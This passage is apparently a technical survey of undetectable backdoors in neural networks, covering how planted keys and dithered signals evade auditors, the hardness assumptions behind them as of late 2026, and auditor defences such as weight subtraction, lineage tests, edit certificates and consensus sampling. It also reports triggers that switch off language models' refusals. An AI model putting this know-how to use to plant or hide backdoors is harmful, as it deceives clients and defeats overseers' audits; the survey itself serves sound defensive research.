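The outsider has all the weights but not the key. A strength above 1 means the key holder can do something for every input that no efficient outsider can do for even one pair. The definition covers only efficient outsiders because anyone with unlimited time could find z by searching.

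For a network of depth d, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least the order of

αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(½+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here α is the factor that the leaky ReLU applies to negative numbers, ε is any positive constant, and γ limits how unevenly a later layer may stretch different directions, with γ = 1 meaning it stretches them all equally. The strength grows exponentially with n/m, the factor by which the first layer reduces the input's dimension, but shrinks with each additional layer.

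In the main worked setting, m is √n and d is n^(1/4), so 10,000 inputs give 100 rows and ten layers, and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. With the usual leaky ReLU factor of 0.01, the ten layers divide this by 10²⁰, and the terms in n and m divide it by about another 10⁴ if ε is ½. If every later layer has γ = 1, the remaining strength is about a million, ignoring constant factors. It falls to about 2,500 at γ = 2 and about 5 at γ = 4. The result allows γ up to 2^(n^(1/5)), which is about 80 for this network, but at that limit the guarantee becomes useful only at around 100,000 inputs.

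The precision of the weights matters too. Rounding the example's planted matrix to the common 32-bit format would increase the entries of Az from 10⁻²⁸ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. An outsider who changes one input by 1 typically changes each entry of the first layer's output by about 1, so the key would still change that output far less. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the entries would be about 0.2, and the key would lose most of its advantage. An attacker might be able to plant z directly in rounded weights, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

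### The Fourier-feature backdoor scores below 1

By this measure, the 2022 backdoor that hides a key in random Fourier features has a strength below 1. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that someone without the key can efficiently generate stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The paper reports this finding but doesn't describe the method.

The 2022 theorem remains correct because it establishes only that auditors cannot detect the key and does not compare the key holder with an outsider. But an undetectable key gives an attacker little advantage if others can do as well without one, and a buyer of such a network should worry about its general fragility at least as much as about a dishonest supplier. The control experiments with random changes, by Collins and colleagues and by van Harskamp, support the same conclusion.

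The ratio is a demanding standard, however, because it compares the outsider's best pair with the key holder's worst. A strength below 1 means that outsiders can match the key's guarantee on at least one pair, but not necessarily for every input.

### Clothing pictures and collision searches

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of ten types of clothing. The network's frozen first layer reduces each image from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings classified about 89% of images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. This suggests that networks can meet the three constraints and still learn something useful.

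They then added a scaled-up copy of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, they first had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. A better comparison would have been the same boot with random noise of equal size added, since noise might move an embedding less than switching to a different boot does.

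The theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. The first layer shortens the input only about threefold, so 2^(n/m) is about 8, and the other terms reduce the guaranteed strength to well below 1. The sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16 against such a network. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact statistical distance for later work.

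A separate experiment tested how easily an outsider could find collisions in a single planted layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 rows. One method picked the shortest column of the matrix, which amounts to changing a single input by 1. Of two methods from the 2025 paper, one chose the entries of the vector one at a time to keep the running total small, and the other rounded a vector that the matrix sends to zero. Even with the best of 100 runs for each of the 2025 methods, the smallest result was about 200 to 400 million times larger than the planted vector's.

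But these planted vectors are far smaller than the theorem allows. By the counting formula above, the chance that an honest matrix of this size contains any ±1 vector as good is below 10⁻⁷⁰, so an auditor with unlimited time would recognise the planted vector as an anomaly. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that efficient auditors might still fail, but nobody has proved it. They also report that every row of one backdoored matrix passed a standard test for Gaussian numbers, but that test examines each row separately and does not check whether all the rows are nearly orthogonal to a single direction.

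Lattice reduction is the more serious threat. LLL, a 1982 method for finding short vectors in lattices, is guaranteed to find the planted vector if κ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 15 rows, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL fail in larger cases, but an attacker can reduce these errors by computing with more digits. The tests also did not include BKZ, a stronger method. The very large strengths in these experiments may therefore overstate how well the secret is protected.

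### What the key cannot do

The key holder cannot use z to choose the model's output, because adding z changes every input number by 1 but barely changes the output. A refused application stays refused. The theorem also covers only a z chosen at random, which rules out planting the difference between two particular photographs. In a picture, z looks like faint static. A person would still recognise the boot, and the model would be right to treat it as the same boot. The collision becomes a clear mistake only if the attacker adds enough static that the picture should no longer count as a boot.

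A client can also weaken the backdoor without detecting it, by adding a little Gaussian noise to the first layer after delivery. With 10,000 inputs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes the layer's output on ordinary inputs by about 1%. It also raises the entries of Az to about 1, which an outsider can match by changing one input by 1. This reduces the strength to about 1 or less, although z would still have only about a hundredth of the effect of an ordinary change of the same size. Bogdanov and colleagues did not test this defence. Alam and Saalmann describe another remedy, client-supplied randomness, which would prevent the attack altogether if the client could check that the trainer used it.

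### The same vector as proof of ownership

Bogdanov and colleagues also present the backdoor as a way to prove who made a model. The maker reveals z, and anyone can check the claim by running the model on the all-zero input and on z. The verifier accepts if the two outputs are close enough. Nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes, even with all the weights. Models with the planted proof have nearly the same distribution as honestly trained ones.

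Revealing z works as proof only once, because anyone who sees it can then make the same claim. The maker can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the maker knows a suitable vector without revealing it. Such proofs usually require a lot of computation, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be practical because the check is so simple.

However, the vector shows only who generated the first layer. If another developer copied that layer and trained new layers on top of it, the original maker's vector would probably still pass. A thief could try to erase the proof by adding the same 1% noise that protects a client.

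## How firm the hardness assumptions are at the end of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted a famous hardness hypothesis and found a much faster quantum algorithm for a family of lattice problems that underlie new encryption standards. Neither result breaks any of the backdoors described in the earlier sections, but some have a much wider safety margin than others.

### How hard each problem has to be

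A polynomial-time algorithm takes about n^c steps for some fixed c, and an exponential one takes 2^(cn). A subexponential algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c above zero, once n is large enough. Quasi-polynomial algorithms, which take around n^(log n) steps, are among the fastest subexponential algorithms that are still slower than polynomial. At n = 1,024, n² is about a million, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, and 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

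| Result | Problem it rests on | Hardness it needs | Best known attack on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | one-way functions | no polynomial-time attack | depends on the function, near exhaustive search for good hash functions |
| Fourier features (2022) | worst-case lattice problems, through CLWE | no polynomial-time attack | exponential |
| Random ReLU layer (2022), dithered classifiers (2026) | sparse PCA detection, with planted clique as support | no polynomial-time attack | quasi-polynomial for planted clique, subexponential for sparse PCA |
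| Obfuscated networks, hidden triggers in circuits (2024) | one-way functions and obfuscation | subexponential hardness, for the best-founded obfuscators | subexponential, or polynomial on a quantum computer |
| Random projections (2026) | none for undetectability, worst-case lattice problems for the value of the key | no polynomial-time attack | exponential |

One-way functions are the safest assumption because the attacker needs only one function that works. If somebody breaks RSA, an attacker can switch to hash-based signatures for backdoors in new models, but models already delivered keep their RSA public keys.

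The backdoor proofs also need lattice problems to be much less hard than some researchers hypothesize. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (2026) states the strong hypothesis that finding even moderately short vectors in N dimensions takes 2^(εN) steps for some ε above zero. "Moderately short" means within a polynomial factor of the radius of the smallest ball that holds N independent lattice vectors. An attack taking 2^(√N) steps would refute this hypothesis without affecting the backdoor theorems.

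The best attacks on ordinary learning with errors (LWE) improved slightly in September. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves a running time of 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for two ranges of parameters. The divisor ln ln n is only about 1.8 at n = 500. Neither range includes the parameters used in the classic proof that LWE is as hard as worst-case lattice problems, where the modulus and the error both grow polynomially.

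Planted clique has a much narrower margin. Polynomial-time methods find a planted group of k points among n once k is at least some multiple of √n, and for smaller groups a searcher can first guess a few members. In the earlier example of 60 planted points among 10,000, about one triple of points in five million lies entirely inside the group. For such a triple, the points joined to all three are the other 57 members and about 1,250 non-members. Since 57 is larger than √1,250, which is about 35, standard methods now find the group. The search takes a few million rounds, which a laptop could manage. For k = n^0.4, for example, the number of members to guess grows like log n, so the total work is n^O(log n).

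*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists the evidence that no polynomial-time method exists for such small groups. Most of this evidence consists of proofs about restricted families of algorithms, including statistical queries, low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares relaxations. These proofs cover most of the techniques tried so far, but they don't rule out a new kind of algorithm. Because planted clique can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, its assumed hardness cannot support a claim that sparse PCA takes longer than that.

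Obfuscation requires the most demanding assumptions. The best-founded constructions, which Bogdanov and colleagues cite, need several assumptions to hold at once. These constructions also need subexponential hardness, meaning that for some ε above zero, attacks taking 2^(n^ε) steps still fail. The usual proof goes through all 2ⁿ possible inputs one at a time, so the attacker's advantage at each step must be small enough that the total stays small.

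One of the assumptions concerns pairings, an operation available on certain elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break that assumption in polynomial time. An attacker worried about auditors with such a machine would have to use the lattice-based obfuscators, whose assumptions are newer and less tested.

### What a break would give an auditor

The proofs show how to turn an auditor into a solver for one of these problems. Somebody who had a solver would want to do the reverse, and how easy that is depends on the construction.

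The solver is easiest to use against the Fourier-feature backdoor, because an auditor could input the hidden weights directly. For the dithered image classifiers, the auditor would first need the original classifier in order to subtract its weights.

Forging signatures would not help a black-box auditor, who cannot see the public key that a forgery must match. An auditor with the weights can already see the signature check, and could use forged signatures to produce triggers. The random-projection backdoor would stay undetectable even if every problem in NP had a practical algorithm, though its key might then give its holder no advantage.

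Breaking these assumptions would not give a general backdoor detector. A CLWE solver finds Gaussian pancakes, but it would not help detect a BadNets patch that a network learned from poisoned photographs.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Much of complexity theory used this Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as a starting point.

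The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, using a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that existed by late November.

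None of the backdoor constructions relies on ETH. Most require only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far slower than polynomial. Obfuscation requires subexponential hardness, which is a stronger assumption, but an attack that only divides the exponent by a slowly growing factor doesn't violate it. Despite the similar names, a problem can have a subexponential attack and still be subexponentially hard. For example, an attack taking 2^(n/√log n) steps is subexponential, yet it is slower than 2^(n^0.9) for large n.

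The refutation does rule out exponentially hard one-way functions whose circuits grow only in proportion to the input. Inverting a function computed by a circuit of s gates is a satisfiability problem with about s variables, which the new algorithms solve in 2^o(s) steps. But for a hash function with 256 output bits and on the order of 100,000 gates, trying inputs is much faster than using these algorithms.

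Theorists have had to repair results that did assume ETH. Pasin Manurangsi had used it to show that the densest k-subgraph problem, a worst-case relative of planted clique, is hard to approximate. The day after OpenAI's announcement, he posted a version based on a modified hypothesis, "Almost-ETH". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites this version along with a paper announcing that the "k-Clique hypothesis" has also been refuted. That hypothesis concerns the exact exponent in the running time for finding cliques of a given size in arbitrary graphs. A better exponent doesn't refute the planted clique conjecture, which is only that no polynomial-time method exists for random graphs.

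Cryptographers also adapted the algorithm into attacks. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, reports that researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential classical algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. This is relevant to the pairings used in obfuscation, but subexponential attacks on the curves that support pairings were already known. Those attacks move the problem into a finite field.

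*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives a similar attack on lattices with algebraic structure. ChatGPT wrote the document, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The structure lets the attack encode n-dimensional arithmetic as a network whose number of connections is roughly proportional to n. An unstructured problem has a public matrix with about n² entries, so encoding it directly would take more computation than exhaustive search over a binary secret. The document concludes that, for unstructured problems, the solver starts to help only at astronomical sizes, where no concrete comparison with existing attacks is possible.

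### Structured and unstructured lattices

Anthropic's quantum algorithm, published on November 30, is a separate and larger improvement. For a fixed number of algebraic blocks, it solves certain structured lattice problems in n^O(log n) steps, where n is the degree, a measure of each block's size. The best earlier attacks had mostly ignored the structure. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and expected cryptographers to fall back on generic lattices.

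The Fourier-feature and random-projection backdoors rely on the hardness of problems on generic lattices. An attacker would depend on structured lattices mainly if they chose a signature scheme that uses them, such as the U.S. standard ML-DSA, and they could choose a different scheme.

The news for unstructured lattices was mildly reassuring. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who reviewed the findings, reported that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind cryptography on these lattices. It counted these results and the lack of any better attack as meaningful evidence for the security of such systems. CIRG asked AI laboratories to publish which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the attempts took. Such reports would also help in judging the assumptions behind backdoors, since no comparable attempt to attack planted clique or sparse PCA appears to be public.

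### The weaknesses that nobody has named

Much less is known about the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5. Researchers at each company found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and will not publish the methods used to find them. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

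The American government issued two notices on December 2. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether elliptic curves are affected.

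The undisclosed weaknesses are probably not a general attack on lattices, however, because the post-quantum standards are excluded. Several of those standards use structured lattices, and an efficient attack on arbitrary lattices would also work on structured ones. Backdoors that rely on the hardness of lattice problems are therefore probably safe from these weaknesses. If the weaknesses concern elliptic curves, they could affect triggers signed with Ed25519 and perhaps pairing-based obfuscation.

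The theorems require that no efficient attack exists, but because of this secrecy, the public can know only that nobody has published one. An auditor inside a laboratory with an unpublished attack might detect or trigger a backdoor that everyone else still considers secure.

### Growing dimension and fixed width

An asymptotic hardness assumption concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so changing the problem's behaviour at every size up to 10¹⁰⁰ would not affect whether the assumption is true. An auditor of a ResNet-18 classifier wants to know how hard the problem is at n = 512, the number of inputs to the classifier's last layer.

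The refutation of ETH, a central hypothesis, shows how different the two questions can be. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate the input size at which its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the faster version searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store, so the theorem makes no actual instance easier.

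Anthropic's lattice attack is similarly limited. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it needs a degree far above the 256, 512 or 1,024 used in standardised schemes. According to CIRG, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest parameter sets of the two current standards. The attack scales efficiently with the degree, but those standards increase security by adding blocks of degree 256, which leaves the degree unchanged.

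An attack can also be practical without refuting the asymptotic assumption. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an AI-found attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice signature scheme. The attack still takes exponential time, so it would not affect an assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Ordinary computers can do that much work. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack.

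Cryptographers estimate how much computation the best known attack needs at each key size, then choose a key long enough to leave a margin. If attacks improve, they lengthen the key. Somebody planting a backdoor in a published architecture has less freedom to increase the size, because the architecture fixes the width of each layer, and a ResNet-18 with a much wider last layer would attract attention.

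The form of the guarantee also matters, because the theorem of Choudhary and colleagues would allow an advantage of 1/ln ln d, where d is the layer's width, and this is about 0.55 at d = 512. Lattice cryptographers have public software for estimating how much computation an attack needs at a given size. Somebody could adapt it to the Fourier-feature backdoor, but there appears to be no equivalent for sparse PCA.

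## What a trusted base model and limits on edits let an auditor prove

In the earlier sections, the auditor had nothing to compare the suspect model with. But distributors often say that a checkpoint comes from a published base model, and an auditor who trusts that base model can test the claim.

### Exact copies

The easiest claim to check is that a checkpoint is an exact copy of the trusted base. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit string. With the best known methods, finding a second file with the same hash as a given one would take more than 2²⁰⁰ attempts. The base's developer publishes its hash, and the auditor computes the hash of the downloaded file. If the two match, the files are identical. If the developer also signs the hash, the auditor needs only the developer's public key and doesn't have to trust the website that shows the hash.

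The undetectability proofs don't affect this check, because the auditor no longer has to judge a model by its weights. The bank's check can be secure if Snoogle's signature backdoor is, because both rest on the same assumption.

The hash covers only the files that went into it. An altered tokenizer or loading script could contain a trigger check, so the developer has to hash those files as well. Converting a model to a smaller number format changes the hash. If the conversion involves no randomness, the auditor can repeat it on a verified copy of the base and compare the results. The auditor can check a merge, which averages the weights of several published models, in the same way if the distributor states the proportions. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a way to recover those proportions from small samples of the weights.

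A matching hash shows where a file came from, but not whether the original was free of backdoors. If Snoogle planted a backdoor while training the base model, every exact copy contains it.

### Tests of lineage

More often the distributor says the checkpoint is a fine-tuned version of the base. On Hugging Face, which had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, the field that names a model's base is optional and unverified, according to *modelDNA*. Several groups have therefore developed statistical tests for whether one model descends from another.

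*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the test with the strongest proof. The test relies on the fact that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and standard training methods apply the same rule to every unit, so each reordered copy of a trained model was as likely to arise as the model itself.

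1. The auditor makes, say, 999 randomly reordered copies of the base.
2. The auditor measures how similar the suspect model's weights are to the base and to each copy.
3. If the suspect had been trained independently, the base would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 1,000 similarities. The chance that it comes first is 1 in 1,000.

This false-alarm rate is exact no matter how anyone trained the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that developers had made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens.

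The theorem limits false alarms but not misses. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning, and the test will then probably find nothing. Zhu and colleagues offer another test that matches up the two models' units before comparing them. It withstands shuffling and even the retraining of whole layers, but its false-alarm rate is based on experiments with 141 independent pairs, not a proof.

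Other tests work without the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the random order in which a developer trained the base model on its examples. Later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones, and an independent model should show this pattern only by chance. This also lets the tester provably control the rate of false alarms, but the tester needs the developer's training records. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models give the same output, then tests whether the count is higher than for the most similar unrelated model.

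*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports a black-box method that detected 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate, measured on 770 pairs. At that false-alarm rate, searching 2.9 million repositories for one base model's descendants would produce about 29,000 false matches.

A lineage test can refute the claim that two models are unrelated, but it can't show that the edits were benign. If a distributor copies the base and plants a backdoor in ten columns of its last layer, the resulting model is about as closely related to the base as a model can be. It will pass more easily than a benign model with months of further training. Lineage tests also give positive results for two models that share an ancestor, even if neither descends from the other.

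Lineage is more useful after someone has found a problem in a base model, because it shows which other models may have inherited the problem. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) aims to recover the whole family tree, including which model is the parent, and notes that prompts designed to attack a base model also tend to work on its descendants.

### Subtracting the base

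If the checkpoint has the same architecture as the base, the auditor can subtract the base's weights from the checkpoint's. The difference contains every change the distributor made, including legitimate improvements as well as any backdoor.

In ordinary fine-tuned language models, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights reveals a lot. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes this difference for two weight matrices in every layer and extracts the 20 strongest directions from each. It then runs the model on normal traffic and records how closely the activations align with each direction. It flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range.

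Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on nine kinds of backdoored model, in which a trigger phrase switches off the model's refusal to answer harmful requests. In eight of them, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered responses, with under 1% false alarms on normal inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurring often in normal traffic. When they skipped the subtraction and analysed the fine-tuned weights directly, the method worked perfectly on some models and hardly at all on others.

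The proof limits only the rate of false alarms, not the number of missed triggers. If all inputs come from the same distribution, the chance that the nth input sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction is at most 2/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions to monitor, so the bound on the overall false-alarm rate falls to about 1% after 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate fell much sooner. The backdoors in these tests came from poisoned training and were not designed to evade someone who has the base model.

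A strong direction in the difference is also not evidence of wrongdoing. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to popular models from Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute, they found directions for emoji, step-by-step mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. An auditor therefore has to interpret each direction. Examining past traffic will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared in it.

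### When the difference is a sparse PCA sample

The backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues can survive subtraction in theory, because Gaussian dither hides the planted signal. Suppose the auditor subtracts the base and divides by the dither's standard deviation. Each altered column then leaves one vector, drawn from

- N(0, I) if the distributor added only dither,
- N(0, I + θssᵀ) if the distributor also planted a signal along the secret direction s.

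Telling these apart is the sparse PCA detection problem. The proof already assumes the auditor knows the base model's weights, so publishing them doesn't weaken the theorem.

An auditor who knows the base model can tell whether a classifier contains dither, because subtracting the base from the classifier reveals the added noise. The auditor could then refuse every dithered checkpoint and lose little, apart from the occasional supplier who added noise to protect private training data. The other backdoor from May 2026 has no dither to hide it, so subtraction would leave only the planted change. Eggen and colleagues limit their study to cases where the client has no clean model.

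An auditor who accepts dithered checkpoints has to look for the signal. The standard method is a spectral test, which finds the direction along which the difference vectors vary most. Suppose the last layer has d = 512 inputs and the distributor changed t = 22 columns. With so few vectors in so many dimensions, pure noise with a true variance of 1 in every direction has a sample variance of about 34 along the direction the test finds.

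A planted signal can therefore go unnoticed. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) restates a classic result that the largest variance rises only if θ exceeds √(d/t), which is √(512/22) ≈ 4.8 here. At θ = 4, the largest variance stays at about 34, and the direction the auditor finds is almost unrelated to s. At θ = 10, the largest variance rises to about 37. These figures are limits for large matrices, and with 22 vectors the change is more gradual.

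Choudhary and colleagues' theorem requires θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), which is about 11.7 if s has k = 22 non-zero entries. The spectral threshold is only 4.8, so an ordinary spectral test would detect a signal with θ = 10, even though that is below 11.7.

One example at a fixed size doesn't contradict the theorem, but the discrepancy grows with layer width. Choudhary and colleagues use k ≈ √d, which turns their expression into √(d log d / t). This exceeds the spectral threshold √(d/t) by a factor of √(log d), which grows without limit. In wide enough layers, some values of θ therefore satisfy the paper's condition even though a fast, standard test detects the signal. The hardness assumption is false as stated for k = √d. It remains plausible if k grows more slowly than √d, or if the condition drops the logarithm and requires θ to be small compared with k/√t.

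The second repair matches known results about algorithms. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) puts the limit of the best efficient methods at about k/√t, ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit is 4.7 in the example, so knowing that s is sparse hardly helps the auditor when k is close to √d.

The auditor also has options below the threshold. The sum-of-squares test that works against the 2022 ReLU backdoor has an advantage of about 0.27 here at θ = 4.8 and 0.14 at θ = 2.4, if the auditor knows how strong the dither should be. Searching every set of 22 coordinates, which *Sparse PCA* (2020) describes as the best method when computing time doesn't matter, would mean checking about 2 × 10³⁸ sets. But Ding and colleagues found a compromise that searches smaller sets. For θ = 2.4, their formula suggests sets of about four coordinates. There are 2.8 billion of these, few enough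 for an ordinary computer to search. The formula ignores constants and logarithms that matter at this size, so this is only a hint that the hard range is narrow in a layer with 512 inputs.

The networks that Choudhary and colleagues tested far exceed the theorem's limit, and exceed the spectral threshold by even more. For each network, the table gives the thresholds for the actual number of altered columns and the θ calculated from the paper's ratios. For ConvNet, the altered columns are those in its first fully connected layer.

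| Network | d | Altered columns t | k | Spectral threshold √(d/t) | Paper's expression k√(log d / t) | θ in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 4,096 | 39 | 32 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 4,100–16,400 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 10 | 22 | 7.2 | 17.4 | 9,200–25,600 |
| Transformer | 384 | 10 | 19 | 6.2 | 14.7 | 6,400–12,500 |

At these strengths, an auditor with the base could also estimate the secret direction s and narrow down the target class. For ResNet-18, the direction from the spectral test would match s almost perfectly, with a squared cosine above 0.99. Choudhary and colleagues recovered s similarly when they checked their own assumptions, by extracting the strongest direction from the difference between the backdoored and dithered weights. The auditor could then project each column's difference onto s. The target has the largest positive coefficient, but the auditor knows s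 only up to its sign, so this would leave two candidate classes.

In the experiments, the secret direction was sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates. This could defeat a search for a few unusual coordinates, but a spectral test gives the same result under any rotation.

### Certificates from bounded edits

An auditor who can't tell honest edits from hostile ones can instead limit how much damage any edit can do. This is simplest when the distributor may change only the last layer's weights.

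Let φ be the list of features that the network computes for an input, and let Δ be the matrix of changes, with one column δ for each class. The edit changes the gap between the scores of classes a and b by ⟨δₐ − δ_b, φ⟩, which is at most ‖δₐ − δ_b‖ · ‖φ‖. The vector δₐ − δ_b is what Δ produces from a vector with +1 in position a, −1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so

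|change in the gap| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ · ‖φ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch any vector.

If the base model's top class leads every other class by more than this bound, the edited model must give the same answer. For example, if the features have length 10 and ‖Δ‖ is 0.2, the bound is about 2.8. The edit cannot change the answer on an input where the base model's lead is 5, but it might change the answer where the lead is 2.

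The certificate also holds for triggered inputs. The edit doesn't change the earlier layers, so the auditor can compute φ and the base's lead for any input. The certificate needs no hardness assumption and holds however well the attacker hid the signal. A trigger can work only where the base's lead is small. Attackers may be able to make such inputs by pushing an image towards a boundary, but the bank can send close cases to a person. The certificate guarantees that the edited model gives the same answer as the base, which may still be wrong.

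A worst-case bound is much larger than the shift that typically occurs. For the dither in the ResNet-18 experiments, a rough calculation puts the certificate's bound at 3 to 5, more than ten times the shift measured on nearly all images, because the bound allows for features that line up perfectly with the change. Many images would still qualify, since the bound is below the base's average lead of 6.6 to 8.1. Including the planted signal raises the bound to at least 30, and almost no image would qualify.

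Edits to earlier layers are harder to bound, because each later layer can magnify the change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to compute a permitted range for every weight. The method calculates, layer by layer, which values each unit can produce when the weights vary within given ranges. This takes at most about four times as long as running the model once. If an edit moves a weight outside its permitted range, the user resets that weight to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee holds whatever data or method produced the edit, so it covers malicious edits too.

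Their guarantee is about average performance, so a model with a certified accuracy of 95% can still fail on every triggered input. The same calculation also gives the range of possible outputs for a single input. An auditor could run it on each input as it arrives and accept the answer only if no permitted edit could have changed it. The ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and in deep networks the method may allow almost no change to the early layers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer.

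Limits on the form of an edit can also help. Popular fine-tuning methods such as LoRA restrict the change in each matrix to a low rank, meaning that every column of the change is a combination of the same few vectors. Independent dither in ten columns has rank ten, so a rule capping the last layer's change at rank four would exclude the dither on which Choudhary and colleagues' proof depends. Low-rank backdoors would still be possible, since five of the nine kinds that Zhong and Raghunathan tested came from LoRA training, but this particular proof would not apply to them.

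### Running the base beside the edited model

An auditor who has both models can also run them side by side and accept an answer only when they agree. The base model would have given every accepted answer, so a backdoor in the edit can cause refusals but not wrong approvals. This check needs no bound on the edit and no inspection of the weights, but it also blocks every answer that the edit was meant to improve. It suits a narrow edit, such as a correction to one class, where the auditor can require agreement on all other classes.

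Language models rarely produce the same text twice, so requiring outputs to match exactly is too strict. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a probabilistic version of this requirement, which works as follows for a base model and one edited model.

1. Pick one of the two models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each model assigns to that answer.
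3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the smaller of the two numbers divided by their average.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again, and give up after R rounds.

Suppose a trigger makes the edited model write a harmful answer half the time, while the base would write it once in a thousand times. A round produces this answer with probability 0.2505 and accepts it with probability 0.001/0.2505, so the chance that a round both produces and accepts it is 0.001, the same as the base's rate. In general, no answer can be more than R times as likely as it is from the base alone.

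The procedure often returns no answer if the models assign very different probabilities to most answers, which can easily happen with long texts after substantial fine-tuning. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling is not robust or practical, and proposes a version that uses the record of rejections to identify unsafe models. It considers groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones, so the auditor would need more than one trusted model.

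### Reverting the edit

The auditor can always revert the edit by using the base model, which removes any backdoor the distributor added, along with everything useful in the edit. The auditor can also shrink the edit until the certificate covers as many inputs as the client needs, because halving the change in the last layer halves the bound on the gap. The useful part of the edit shrinks by the same factor. Removing only the strongest directions may preserve more of the useful part, but below the spectral threshold the auditor doesn't know which direction to remove.

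If the distributor supplies the fine-tuning data, the client can repeat the fine-tuning on a verified copy of the base model, or ask for a proof that the distributor trained honestly. Repeating the fine-tuning removes anything the distributor wrote directly into the weights, but not a backdoor that comes from poisoned data, because the client's own training run would plant it again.

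## What control over training lets an auditor prove

If a client trains the model in-house, an attacker can reach it only through the data. In October 2026 Kaneko proved that an attacker who changes only the labels cannot plant a cryptographically hidden trigger rule. If someone else trains the model, the client needs a proof that they did so honestly. Such proofs exist, but they require far too much computation to be practical for training a large model from scratch.

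### Planting a rule through labels

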